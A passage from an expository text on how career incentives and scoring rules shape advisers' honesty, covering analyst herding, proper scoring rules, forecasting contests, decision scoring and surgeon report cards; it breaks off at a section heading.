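Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers of American growth and growth-and-income funds from 1992 to 1994. Fund managers make investment decisions rather than advise on them, but others judge their records too. The researchers counted a manager as "terminated" if the manager left a fund and either disappeared from the industry database or reappeared in charge of less money. This happened in 15.5% of the 1,320 cases, each covering one manager at one fund for one year. Some of those departures were probably voluntary.

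Poor returns raised the risk of termination more for younger managers. A return ten percentage points lower raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger.

Bad results raised young managers' risk of termination more than good results lowered it. For managers under 45, each point below the market's return raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. A bet with equal chances of beating or trailing the market by five points would therefore raise a young manager's chance of termination by about 3.5 points on average. The estimates for older managers showed no such difference between gains and losses.

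Unusual portfolios also raised managers' risk of termination, apart from the effect of their results. Chevalier and Ellison compared managers with the same results but different mixes of industries in their portfolios. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, a mix one standard deviation further from the norm raised the chance of termination by 4.5 percentage points. For a 35-year-old who beat the market, the estimated increase was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. For 45-year-olds, the estimates were 2.7 and 0.4 points.

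Younger managers held more conventional portfolios and took less risk unrelated to the market as a whole, as these incentives suggest they would. But their employers may have been punishing departures from a fund's promised style rather than apparent lack of ability. A company that sells a growth fund has promised its customers a particular kind of investment, and they may object if the manager does something else. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after the press criticized his large holdings, first in technology shares and later in bonds and cash, although his overall performance was outstanding.

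*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts of companies' earnings. They were also more likely to lose them for bold forecasts, even after accounting for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often, which gave them more opportunity to see what others had said.

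In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had a more accurate past record or worked at a larger brokerage, and less likely if they covered more industries. The bolder analysts may have had weaker career concerns, or they may have had better information. An analyst who follows one industry closely, for example, should have more reason to disagree with the consensus.

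### Shared information can look like herding

Honest forecasts can be closer together than the research behind them, so closeness alone doesn't prove herding. Suppose an analyst estimates a company's earnings at 100 from public information and at 110 from her own research, and the two estimates are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 105. A colleague whose equally reliable research gives an estimate of 90 should forecast 95. Their forecasts differ by 10, although their research estimates differ by 20. If the public information is badly wrong, both forecasts will probably miss in the same direction.

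Comparing forecasts with outcomes is more informative than measuring how close the forecasts are to each other. In this example, earnings should exceed the honest forecast of 105 half the time. Assuming both sources have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, earnings will exceed the forecast about 66% of the time if the analyst herds and says 102, and about 34% of the time if the analyst exaggerates and says 108. A researcher would need results from many companies and years, because a recession can make nearly all forecasts too high at once.

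Less reliable research also keeps honest forecasts closer to the consensus. If the errors in the analyst's research had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the honest forecast would be 102. An inexperienced analyst who says 102 may therefore be herding or may know less. The higher risk of dismissal for bold forecasts is better evidence of a motive to herd than the cautious forecasts alone, but it doesn't show how often analysts act on it.

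Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, used two statistical methods to estimate how much weight analysts gave to their own information. On average, analysts gave it more weight than would have made their forecasts most accurate, and so exaggerated their differences from the consensus (anti-herding). They did this more strongly when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. This suggests that wanting to stand out was not their only motive, since that would affect unfavourable forecasts equally.

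Chen and Jiang's result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding that novices deviate less from the consensus than experienced analysts do. In the example where the honest forecast is 105, a novice might say 106 and a veteran 108. The novice would be closer to the consensus, but both would be exaggerating. Comparing younger and older forecasters shows which group is bolder, but not what an honest forecast would have been.

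A decision-maker who knows that an analyst always exaggerates by the same proportion can work back from a forecast of 108 to what the analyst's research found. If the analyst simply repeats the consensus of 100, the decision-maker can't recover that information from the forecast.

### Age, rank and reward

Career concerns affect economic forecasters too, but their effect depends on the survey. Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that forecasters made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established. Those forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy declined significantly with age. The paper used two decades of *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts of output, unemployment and other figures, from dozens of economists and econometric models. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told *The University of Chicago Magazine*, "What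 they get paid for is their reputation", meaning how much they help the firm's image and its search for clients.

The forecasters in *Business Week* became bolder with age, which fits the evidence from analysts and fund managers better than it fits Prendergast and Stole's model, in which the young are too bold. A young forecaster has more to lose from a conspicuous mistake than an established one, who may survive several. With more freedom to disagree, an experienced analyst may report better information, but the older *Business Week* forecasters became less accurate.

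*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and the results contradicted Lamont's. The Philadelphia survey is anonymous, whereas *Business Week* published the names of its forecasters or their firms. A forecaster can't win clients with a striking forecast that nobody can trace, so the difference in results is what we would expect if forecasters cared about their reputations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two surveys may have attracted different people or encouraged different amounts of care.

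An analyst's standing relative to competitors also matters, and it can change within a year. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang used data from 1991 to 2007 to compare analysts who were ahead and behind partway through an annual assessment. Those who were behind were more likely to become bolder afterwards, especially when they were inexperienced or had less time left. Inexperience therefore does not always produce caution. An analyst who is likely to lose has little reason to protect a mediocre record, and prizes for the top few can make a risky forecast more attractive.

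For fund managers, *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* describes a roughly U-shaped relationship between past performance and risk. Managers well ahead of their peers were less likely to be fired and those well behind were more likely to be, but both groups tended to increase their funds' risk relative to others, while those in the middle were more cautious. An evaluator who sees only that an adviser has become bolder therefore can't tell whether it is far ahead of its peers or far behind.

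The employer's business can affect forecasts in the same way. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists and found evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Independent forecasters need potential clients to notice their forecasts, while a bank's economist already has an employer and may worry more about embarrassing it.

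## Can a scoring rule make honesty the best way to build a record?

A bank's economist who tones down a forecast is responding to other people's opinions, which follow no written rule. An evaluator could instead publish a formula and promise to judge advisers only by that. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, an adviser gets the best expected score by reporting what it actually believes. But this holds only if the adviser wants the best expected score and its forecast can't influence the event. Promotions and prizes give advisers other goals, and advice on real decisions often affects the outcome being forecast.

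### Why honesty gives the best expected Brier score

Suppose an adviser believes that an event has probability *p* and states the probability *y*. It expects a score of (1 − *y*)² with probability *p*, and *y*² otherwise. Its expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *p*)*y*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*y* − *p*)²

Both sides multiply out to *p* − 2*py* + *y*². The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same whatever the adviser says, and (*y* − *p*)² is zero if the adviser states its belief and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, the adviser gets its best expected score only by stating its belief. An adviser that believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.22 if it says 80% and 0.25 if it says 50%.

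Under the same formula, small lies carry only a small penalty. Misstating a probability by ten percentage points worsens the score by 0.01 on average, and a one-point misstatement worsens it by 0.0001. An adviser with even a modest reason to stay near the consensus can therefore do so without hurting its score much.

Properness also assumes that the adviser is risk neutral, as Carvalho (2015) points out in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. A risk-neutral adviser cares equally about every unit of score. Suppose an adviser earns $1 minus its Brier score and values money by its square root, so that losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps. If it believed an event was 70% likely, it would report about 65%, because a more moderate forecast makes its pay vary less.

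### Pass marks

A pass mark departs further from risk neutrality. An adviser who narrowly passes gets the same promotion as one with a perfect score, and one who narrowly fails gets nothing.

Suppose an adviser has one question left and believes the event has a 70% chance. If it says 70%, it will score 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If it needs 0.25 or lower to pass, an honest answer fails 30% of the time, while saying 50% scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. If it needs 0.04 or lower, an honest answer always fails, but saying 80% passes whenever the event happens.

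| Highest score that passes | Chance of passing with an honest 70% | Best chance of passing | An answer that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 or higher | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| From 0.25 to just under 0.49 | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| From 0.09 to just under 0.25 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 70% | 80% |

So the same adviser with the same belief hedges under a lenient pass mark and exaggerates under a strict one. Even where no answer beats the honest one, others do just as well. With a pass mark of 0.16, saying 100% also passes 70% of the time.

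The same promotion rule can lead one adviser to hedge and another to exaggerate. Suppose an adviser must average 0.20 or lower over 20 questions, so its scores can add up to at most 4.00. An adviser whose first 19 scores add up to 3.75 can score as high as 0.25 on the last question and still be promoted, so it will hedge. One whose scores add up to 3.96 needs 0.04 or lower, so it will exaggerate. Their averages so far are 0.197 and 0.208, and a difference that small is almost no evidence that one is more able than the other.

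Drawing the pass mark at random would restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose the evaluator draws a number between 0 and 1 after the adviser has answered, and passes the adviser if its score is no higher than that number. The chance of passing is then 1 minus the score. An adviser that believes an event is 70% likely has a 79% chance of passing if it says 70%, 78% if it says 80%, and 75% if it says 50%. But this is a poor way to choose advisers, because one that knows nothing and always says 50% also passes 75% of the time.

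### Contests

In a contest, the score needed to win depends on how well rivals do. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, here called Ana and Ben. Ana thinks an event has an 80% chance, and Ben thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, Ana wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens. This worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825 but raises her chance of the prize from 20% to 80%. If Ben expects this, he has a reason to forecast more than 95%.

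Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest of this type in 2007. As Witkowski and colleagues describe the model, two forecasters predict one event, and each wants some mixture of a good score under a proper scoring rule and a bonus for beating the other. When they compete for rank, they typically state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

A slight distortion can win more often than an extreme one. Suppose three people estimate a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest estimate wins. If all three say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance. If one of them instead says slightly less than 0.5 while the others stay at 0.5, that person wins almost half the time, but saying 0 would win only a quarter of the time. The best distortion depends on what rivals are likely to say, so contestants have a reason to study their rivals as well as the question.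 Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on the data-science platform Kaggle, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Exaggeration does not always hurt those who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others, which found that under a common model of forecasters' information, a simple average of contestants' forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all rely partly on the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight, and exaggeration can offset this. But better methods of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can take advantage of honest answers. The benefit also comes from averaging several forecasts, so it doesn't apply when a decision-maker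 has only one adviser.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much contestants gain by distorting their forecasts. In a five-question tournament, a forecaster who knew the true probability of every possible answer competed against 30 others. When forecasting honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

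In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters picked the question they thought closest to 50% and moved their answer at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than any other group, and the honest, highly skilled forecasters came last, behind even the unskilled ones. This strategy gives a worse score on average, but it occasionally produces one high enough to win a prize.

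This advantage shrinks as a tournament adds questions, because luck matters less. Sempere and Lawsen found that the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller after about ten questions. But the advantage can persist when forecasters distort more of their answers or face more rivals. In a simulation with 30 questions and 100 participants, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for some less accurate forecasters whose scores varied more.

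### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest can have only a finite number of results, but a forecaster can hold any of infinitely many beliefs, so some dishonest forecasts must do as well as honest ones.

Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. Each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. The organizer subtracts each forecaster's Brier score from 1 to get a mark. Each forecaster's chance then rises or falls by 1/*n* times the amount by which their mark is above or below the average of the others' marks.

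If Ana and Ben are honest, Ana's chance of winning the prize will be 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Given her beliefs, that averages 50.5%. If she says 95% instead, her chance averages 49.4%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. This also works for advisers who dislike risk, because with only one prize at stake, the best they can do is maximize their chance of winning it.

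The lottery gives the better forecaster only a small advantage. Even if Ana's 80% is exactly right, she wins 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other contest between two forecasters on one event can pick the better one more often while keeping honesty the best strategy. For a series of independent questions, they propose running a lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win.

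The number of questions needed can be very large. Suppose Ana and Ben answer many independent questions, the true chance is always 80%, and Ana always says 80% while Ben always says 90%. Ana would need about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries. About 170 would be enough if the evaluator could count on both to answer this way and compared their total Brier scores instead. The lottery therefore preserves the incentive to be honest by discarding most of the evidence about who is better. If the outcomes of all the questions depend on the same event, adding more questions doesn't help under either method.

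A lottery also fails if forecasters care more about their ranking than about the prize. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who want to advertise a top ranking still have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, particularly if they can enter many contests and publicize only their successes. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, but an adviser building a track record needs others to know about it.

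### Scoring on forecasting platforms

Some platforms used scoring formulas that weren't proper. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in Good Judgment Open's scoring. The platform averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the average covered only the few days until then.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster who says 10% for two weeks and then 0% has an expected score of 0.081, where lower is better. One who believes 10% but says 74% for the first two weeks gets the best expected score, 0.026. This is because the high forecast counts for the whole time the question is open if the event happens, but for only two of 52 weeks if it doesn't. Giving the two weeks the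 same weight in both cases fixes this, and Metaculus's scoring already did so.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the issue during a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, but other participants had voted against fixing it. It also said that its separate platform for professional forecasters used a proper scoring rule. This was the situation in 2021, and the platforms' rules may have changed since.

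Forecasters can respond to a flawed formula without noticing the flaw. Some will rise in the rankings because their habits happen to suit the formula, while others will adjust their forecasts in response to their scores. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The consensus forecast started too high, which the flaw would encourage. They doubt that forecasters inflated it deliberately, and one question is weak evidence that the formula was the cause.

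Even with a proper formula, ranking forecasters against one another discourages them from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use the explanations. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because keeping their reasoning to themselves gave them an advantage. Eight of the top ten had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. Writing comments also takes time, so competition may explain only part of the low rate. Either way, without the reasons behind a forecast, it is harder for the decision-maker to know when to stop relying on it.

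### Advice that changes the action

Advice about a decision affects what happens next, unlike a forecast of rain. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.05. An adviser knows this and reports a probability of success for each. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher reported probability, and the evaluator scores only the forecast for that action, since nobody can find out how the other would have turned out.

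If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker takes A and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser claims that A has only a 1% chance of success, the decision-maker takes B. This lowers the chance of success from 60% to 5%, but improves the adviser's expected score to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

The adviser has reduced *p*(1 − *p*), the part of its expected score that it could not change when its forecast had no influence on events. Its forecast for B was honest. If it repeated this strategy, its record would contain only accurate forecasts, because its false claims about A would never be tested. An evaluator examining the record would find excellent calibration and a very good Brier score.

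Paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for wind hasn't improved. If the expert reports one-third for solar but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

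Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can give an adviser a strict incentive to be honest about every action if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended this to groups of advisers who forecast in turn, and found that such an incentive requires every action to have some chance of being taken. If the decision-maker never takes a particular action, an adviser who thinks it is excellent and one who thinks it is terrible face the same rewards, so at least one of them has no reason to be honest. There are some technical exceptions for a single adviser, but Chen and colleagues think they are unlikely to be useful.

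If every action does have some chance of being taken, the evaluator can restore honesty by dividing the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The adviser's expected score is then the sum of its expected Brier scores for A and B, regardless of which action its forecasts favor. Honest forecasts give 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Claiming that A has a 0.01 chance gives 0.6356, so the lie no longer improves the adviser's score.

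Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question from each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

This requires the decision-maker to sometimes take an action it believes is worse. With honest advice and a 10% chance of taking B, the chance of success falls from 60% to 54.5%. Reducing B's chance to 1% raises it to 59.5% but makes the scores much noisier. An adviser who honestly gave B a 5% chance of success would score 90 if the decision-maker took B and it succeeded, compared with at most about 0.36 for an honest forecast on A. One such result could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Advisers must also believe that the decision-maker would take the worse action, which becomes less plausible as the stakes rise.

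### Asking for a recommendation instead

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an alternative that doesn't require randomness. The adviser recommends one action and forecasts only the results of that action. The decision-maker follows the recommendation, and the adviser's pay depends on the forecast and the actual outcome. The rules that make honesty the adviser's best strategy give the adviser a stake in the decision-maker's success.

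For example, the evaluator could award 1 point if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails, then subtract the Brier score. If the action's true chance of success is *p*, an honest adviser expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² points, so it does best by recommending the action most likely to succeed. It expects 0.36 points for A and 0.0025 for B, so it recommends A. It also has no reason to exaggerate, because saying 90% instead of 60% would lower its expected points to 0.27. If the evaluator used the Brier score alone, the adviser would do better by recommending actions whose results are easy to predict, including near-certain failures.

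The decision-maker learns much less this way, because the adviser reveals nothing about the actions it didn't recommend. The decision-maker can't tell whether A was much better than B or only slightly. Chen and colleagues' version of the approach also works for only one adviser.

The points also make a poor track record. An adviser whose best option has a 90% chance of success expects 0.81 points, while an equally good adviser whose best option has a 20% chance expects 0.04. An evaluator who compared their totals would mostly be measuring how hard their problems were.

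With two or more advisers, the decision-maker can get honest forecasts and still always take the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores advisers against each other, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two advisers know that action A has a 0.6 chance of success and action B has a 0.05 chance, and the decision-maker takes the action with the higher average forecast. If one adviser says 0.01 for A and the other honestly says 0.6, the average is 0.305, so the decision-maker still takes A and the liar can expect to lose to its rival. To get B chosen, the liar would have to give B more than a 0.55 chance, even if it gave A no chance. B would then probably fail, and the liar would lose to its rival. An adviser also gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards an action whose outcome is easy to forecast, because its rival can forecast it just as easily.

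Sometimes the decision-maker's choice doesn't affect the outcome. The retailer in the earlier example will find out what demand was whether or not it bought the right to return its stock. In such cases, according to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), an evaluator can score a recommendation by what it would have been worth given the outcome, even if nobody followed it. Unlike a count of right answers, this gives large losses more weight than small ones. This method can't be used when the outcome depends on the action, as it does for A and B.

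All of these methods assume that the adviser cares only about its score. An adviser who will run the solar project if the company chooses it has another reason to mislead. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate experts for decisions that go against their interests, which removes their reason to distort their forecasts. Chen and colleagues note that this model covers only forecasts of events that the decision doesn't affect.

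### Tests that the uninformed can pass

An evaluator who relies on calibration instead of a score can't assume that a well-calibrated adviser is knowledgeable. The earlier forecaster who always gave rain a 30% chance was well calibrated, but only had to know how often it rained. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an adviser doesn't need to know even that. By choosing its forecasts partly at random, it can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, as long as nobody can see its random choices before the outcomes are settled.

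The adviser does this by looking at its own past errors. Suppose it rained on 10 of the 20 days when it said 40%, two more than forecast, and on 9 of the 20 days when it said 50%, one fewer than forecast. Today it says 40% with probability one-third and 50% with probability two-thirds. If it rains, the error at 40% would grow and the error at 50% would shrink. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. The adviser chooses the probabilities so that the two effects nearly cancel out whatever the weather does. If it keeps doing this and uses a fine enough scale of forecasts, it can make its average calibration error as small as it likes.

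This adviser knows nothing about tomorrow's weather, so even a long record of good calibration does not prove knowledge. The Brier score is harder to game. If it rained on 30% of days and past weather gave no clue which ones, this adviser would score no better than one who always said 30%, and worse than one who could tell wet days from dry ones. An evaluator who checks both calibration and the Brier score can detect this method, provided they know what score an uninformed adviser would get on the same questions.

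An adviser who has some information can still adjust its forecasts to look more knowledgeable than it is. Deb, Pai and Said studied this problem in 2018, with election forecasters as their motivating example. In their model, the evaluator wants to hire only good forecasters and can't pay for accuracy. The forecaster receives information over time and may misreport it to seem more able. They found that, if the evaluator's decision can't involve chance, the best method is to judge the forecaster on a single prediction made at a carefully chosen time.

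A prediction can come too early or too late to separate good forecasters from weak ones. Suppose that six months before an election, good forecasters pick the winner 60% of the time and weak ones 50%. A month before, the figures are 90% and 60%, and on the last day they are 99% and 98%. The prediction a month before the vote is the most informative about ability. If the evaluator ignores all the other predictions, the forecaster can't improve its chances by distorting them, but it also has no reason to work on them.

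## How does the choice of questions shape a record?

In Deb, Pai and Said's model, the evaluator decides which prediction will count, but advisers often have some say in what they are judged on. A consultant can decline a project, and an analyst can wait a month before publishing. An adviser can therefore improve its record without improving its judgment. It can choose questions that are easy or that resolve soon and clearly, wait until the answer is nearly known, or word its advice so that nobody can mark it wrong.

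Suppose Clara and David both advise on easy and hard questions. David is better at both kinds, but he takes mostly hard ones. For the Brier scores, suppose also that each of them states a probability equal to their actual accuracy.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Right on easy questions | 90% | 92% |
| Right on hard questions | 60% | 70% |
| Share of questions that are hard | 10% | 80% |
| Right overall | 87% | 74% |
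| Mean Brier score | 0.105 | 0.183 |
| Right overall if half the questions were hard | 75% | 81% |

Clara and David are both honest, but Clara scores better, even under a proper scoring rule, because she answers questions whose outcomes are less uncertain.

David's advice may still be worth much more than Clara's. If the decision-maker would get 88% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right without help, Clara adds about 3 right answers per 100 questions and David adds about 17.

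The division of work is also sensible. With 100 questions of each kind, giving Clara the easy ones and David the hard ones produces 160 right answers, while swapping them produces 152. But if the evaluator promotes advisers based on their overall percentage of right answers, David has a reason to start refusing hard questions.

Prosecutors judged by their conviction rates would have a similar incentive. Suppose a prosecutor has 60 cases with a 95% chance of conviction and 40 with a 50% chance. Taking all of them to court would produce 77 convictions on average, a rate of 77%. Dropping the 40 weaker cases would reduce the average to 57 convictions but raise the rate to 95%. The rate would be the same whether dropping those cases was right, perhaps because the suspects were innocent, or wrong, perhaps because the crimes were serious but hard to prove.

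### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only using what their databases recorded, and a surgeon often knows more than that about a patient. In a survey published in 1996, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

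*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons for surgeons to avoid very ill patients. A few unexpected deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few unexpected survivals do much less to improve it. Weak surgeons can also hide their lack of skill by treating healthy patients, because good and weak surgeons' results differ less on those patients. Clara could similarly hide that she is weaker than David by answering easy questions. David would have a 95% chance of finishing with the better record if each of them answered about 120 hard questions, but with easy questions it would take about 1,100 each.

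To measure the effect of the report cards, the researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for the elderly. The data covered about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can turn down candidates for a bypass but can't choose who has a heart attack, so the data on heart attack patients show what happened to people who might have needed the operation, whether or not they got it.

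The researchers used hospital spending on patients in the previous year to measure how ill they were. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of 13.1%. The entire increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Those who had been in hospital became less likely to have angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery without open surgery.

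These sicker patients did worse. Compared with the change among healthier patients, their readmission rate rose by about 2.3 percentage points for heart failure and about 0.5 points for another heart attack. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but not significantly in another. Healthier patients gained little from their extra operations. Average hospital spending rose by about 4%, although this increase was not significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours.

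The surgical record improved over the same period, with the share of bypass patients who died within a year falling by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had found a similar fall and concluded that the report cards had improved care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute it to surgeons operating on healthier people.

Some of the sorting probably helped. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in how ill they were, and teaching hospitals in the two states received more of the severe cases. This is an improvement if very ill patients gain most from a good hospital, although teaching status is only a rough guide to quality. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the harm was greater than the benefit in the short run. They had at most four years of data after the report cards began, and they note that weak surgeons might later leave the field and others might improve.

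### Which companies analysts cover

Stock analysts choose which companies to follow, and they tend to pick those they think will do well. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, studied 523 analysts who reported on 3,774 stocks between 1987 and 1994. They compared analysts' ratings of newly added stocks with their ratings of stocks they already covered. To avoid mistaking existing coverage for new coverage, they counted a stock as added only if the analyst's coverage of it first appeared in the data more than six months after the analyst did.

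*Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance* (Sun and Liu, 2010) uses the same data and reports that analysts rated 43.8% of added stocks "strong buy", compared with 23.7% of stocks they already covered. They rated only 2.4% of added stocks "sell" or "strong sell", compared with 9.6% of those they already covered. Before dropping a stock, analysts rated it lower than stocks they kept.

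The companies' later profits were consistent with these choices. In the next financial year, the median added company earned a return on shareholders' equity 6.0 percentage points above its industry's median, compared with 4.4 points for companies with continuing coverage. Companies that analysts dropped did worse than those they kept, and Sun and Liu found this even among companies with the same final rating. Being dropped was therefore a sign of worse performance, but analysts didn't issue a new rating to tell investors.

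If analysts are less likely to cover companies they think badly of, an investor who reads only the published ratings will get too favourable a picture, even if every rating is honest. Suppose an analyst thinks well of 40 companies out of 100 and badly of 60. If she covers all 40 of the first group and half of the second, 57% of her ratings will be favourable. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) uses analysts' decisions about coverage as evidence of what they expect.

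It is less clear how much of this selection is meant to improve analysts' records. According to *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, McNichols suggested that analysts gain a reputation by finding winning stocks, but she also gave commercial reasons. Any investor might buy a recommended stock, but only those who already own a stock are likely to sell it, so good news brings in more trading commissions. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with companies' managers, who provide information and may hire the analyst's employer as their investment bank.

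Selective coverage may also put analysts' effort where it is most useful. McNichols and O'Brien found that analysts worked harder on stocks they had just added and forecast those companies' earnings more accurately. But investors who own the neglected companies are worse off, and they may need advice most when an analyst loses interest.

### Choosing when to answer

An adviser who will be up for promotion in a year gains nothing from a forecast that resolves in ten years. It could spend its time on forty questions about next month's sales, or on whether a new factory will still be profitable in a decade. The company may have far more at stake in the factory, but only the sales forecasts will be in the record when the evaluator reviews it. The adviser also has reason to avoid questions such as whether a merger will "strengthen the company", because the evaluator might mark the same answer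 right or wrong.

Evaluators also have good reason to like questions with quick, clear answers, because they can tell skill from luck much better with forty outcomes in a year than with one. But skill at forecasting next month's sales may be weak evidence of good judgment over a decade.

Waiting improves the record even when the question stays the same. Suppose the retailer must order summer stock in March. An adviser who thinks there is a 70% chance of High demand has an expected Brier score of 0.21. By late May, advance orders have raised that probability to 95%, and the expected score of an honest forecast has fallen to 0.0475. The adviser is no better at forecasting, and its answer comes too late to affect the March order.

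Analysts seem to take longer to report bad news. In McNichols and O'Brien's study, the median gap was 98 days between upgrades of a stock and 127 days between downgrades. Stanford Graduate School of Business suggests that some analysts wait to see whether the next news will be better, or wait until someone else has published the bad news.

An evaluator who considers when a forecast was made can reward speaking early. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an adviser who chooses whether and when to predict an event. Experts may privately learn the outcome before it becomes public, while "quacks" never do. Advisers know which type they are and care about their reputation both before and after the outcome is known.

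A numerical version has two periods, two equally likely outcomes and equal numbers of experts and quacks. An expert has a 50% chance of learning the outcome in the first period and, failing that, a 50% chance in the second. Experts report the outcome as soon as they learn it and otherwise stay silent. Reputation is the probability the evaluator assigns to the adviser being an expert, and the adviser values it at the square of the corresponding odds. Under these assumptions, quacks guess 52% of the time in the first period, and quacks who are still silent guess 59% of the time in the second.

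In this model, an adviser's reputation starts at 50%. Predicting in the first period lowers it to 48.8% until the outcome is known, while staying silent raises it to 51.3%. A correct prediction then raises it to 65.6% if made early and 64.2% if made late. A wrong prediction reduces it to zero, because experts in the model never make mistakes. An adviser who never predicts finishes at 56.0%, so staying silent is a safe way to gain some reputation without adding any answers to the record.

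Early predictions are slightly more reliable in this example, with 74.4% right against 73.7% of later ones. Smirnov and Starkov cite several studies in which earlier forecasts of company earnings were also more informative. Other economists usually attribute this to herding by later analysts, but this model produces it with only one adviser. It does so only if a top reputation is worth disproportionately more than a middling one, as in a business where a few stars win most of the clients. Otherwise, everyone who makes a prediction does so on the same date.

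The model also assumes that an expert either learns the outcome for certain or learns nothing. When evidence builds up gradually, as it does for the retailer, later forecasts should be more accurate, so a record that ignores dates will favour advisers who wait.

### Advice that affects what the evaluator learns

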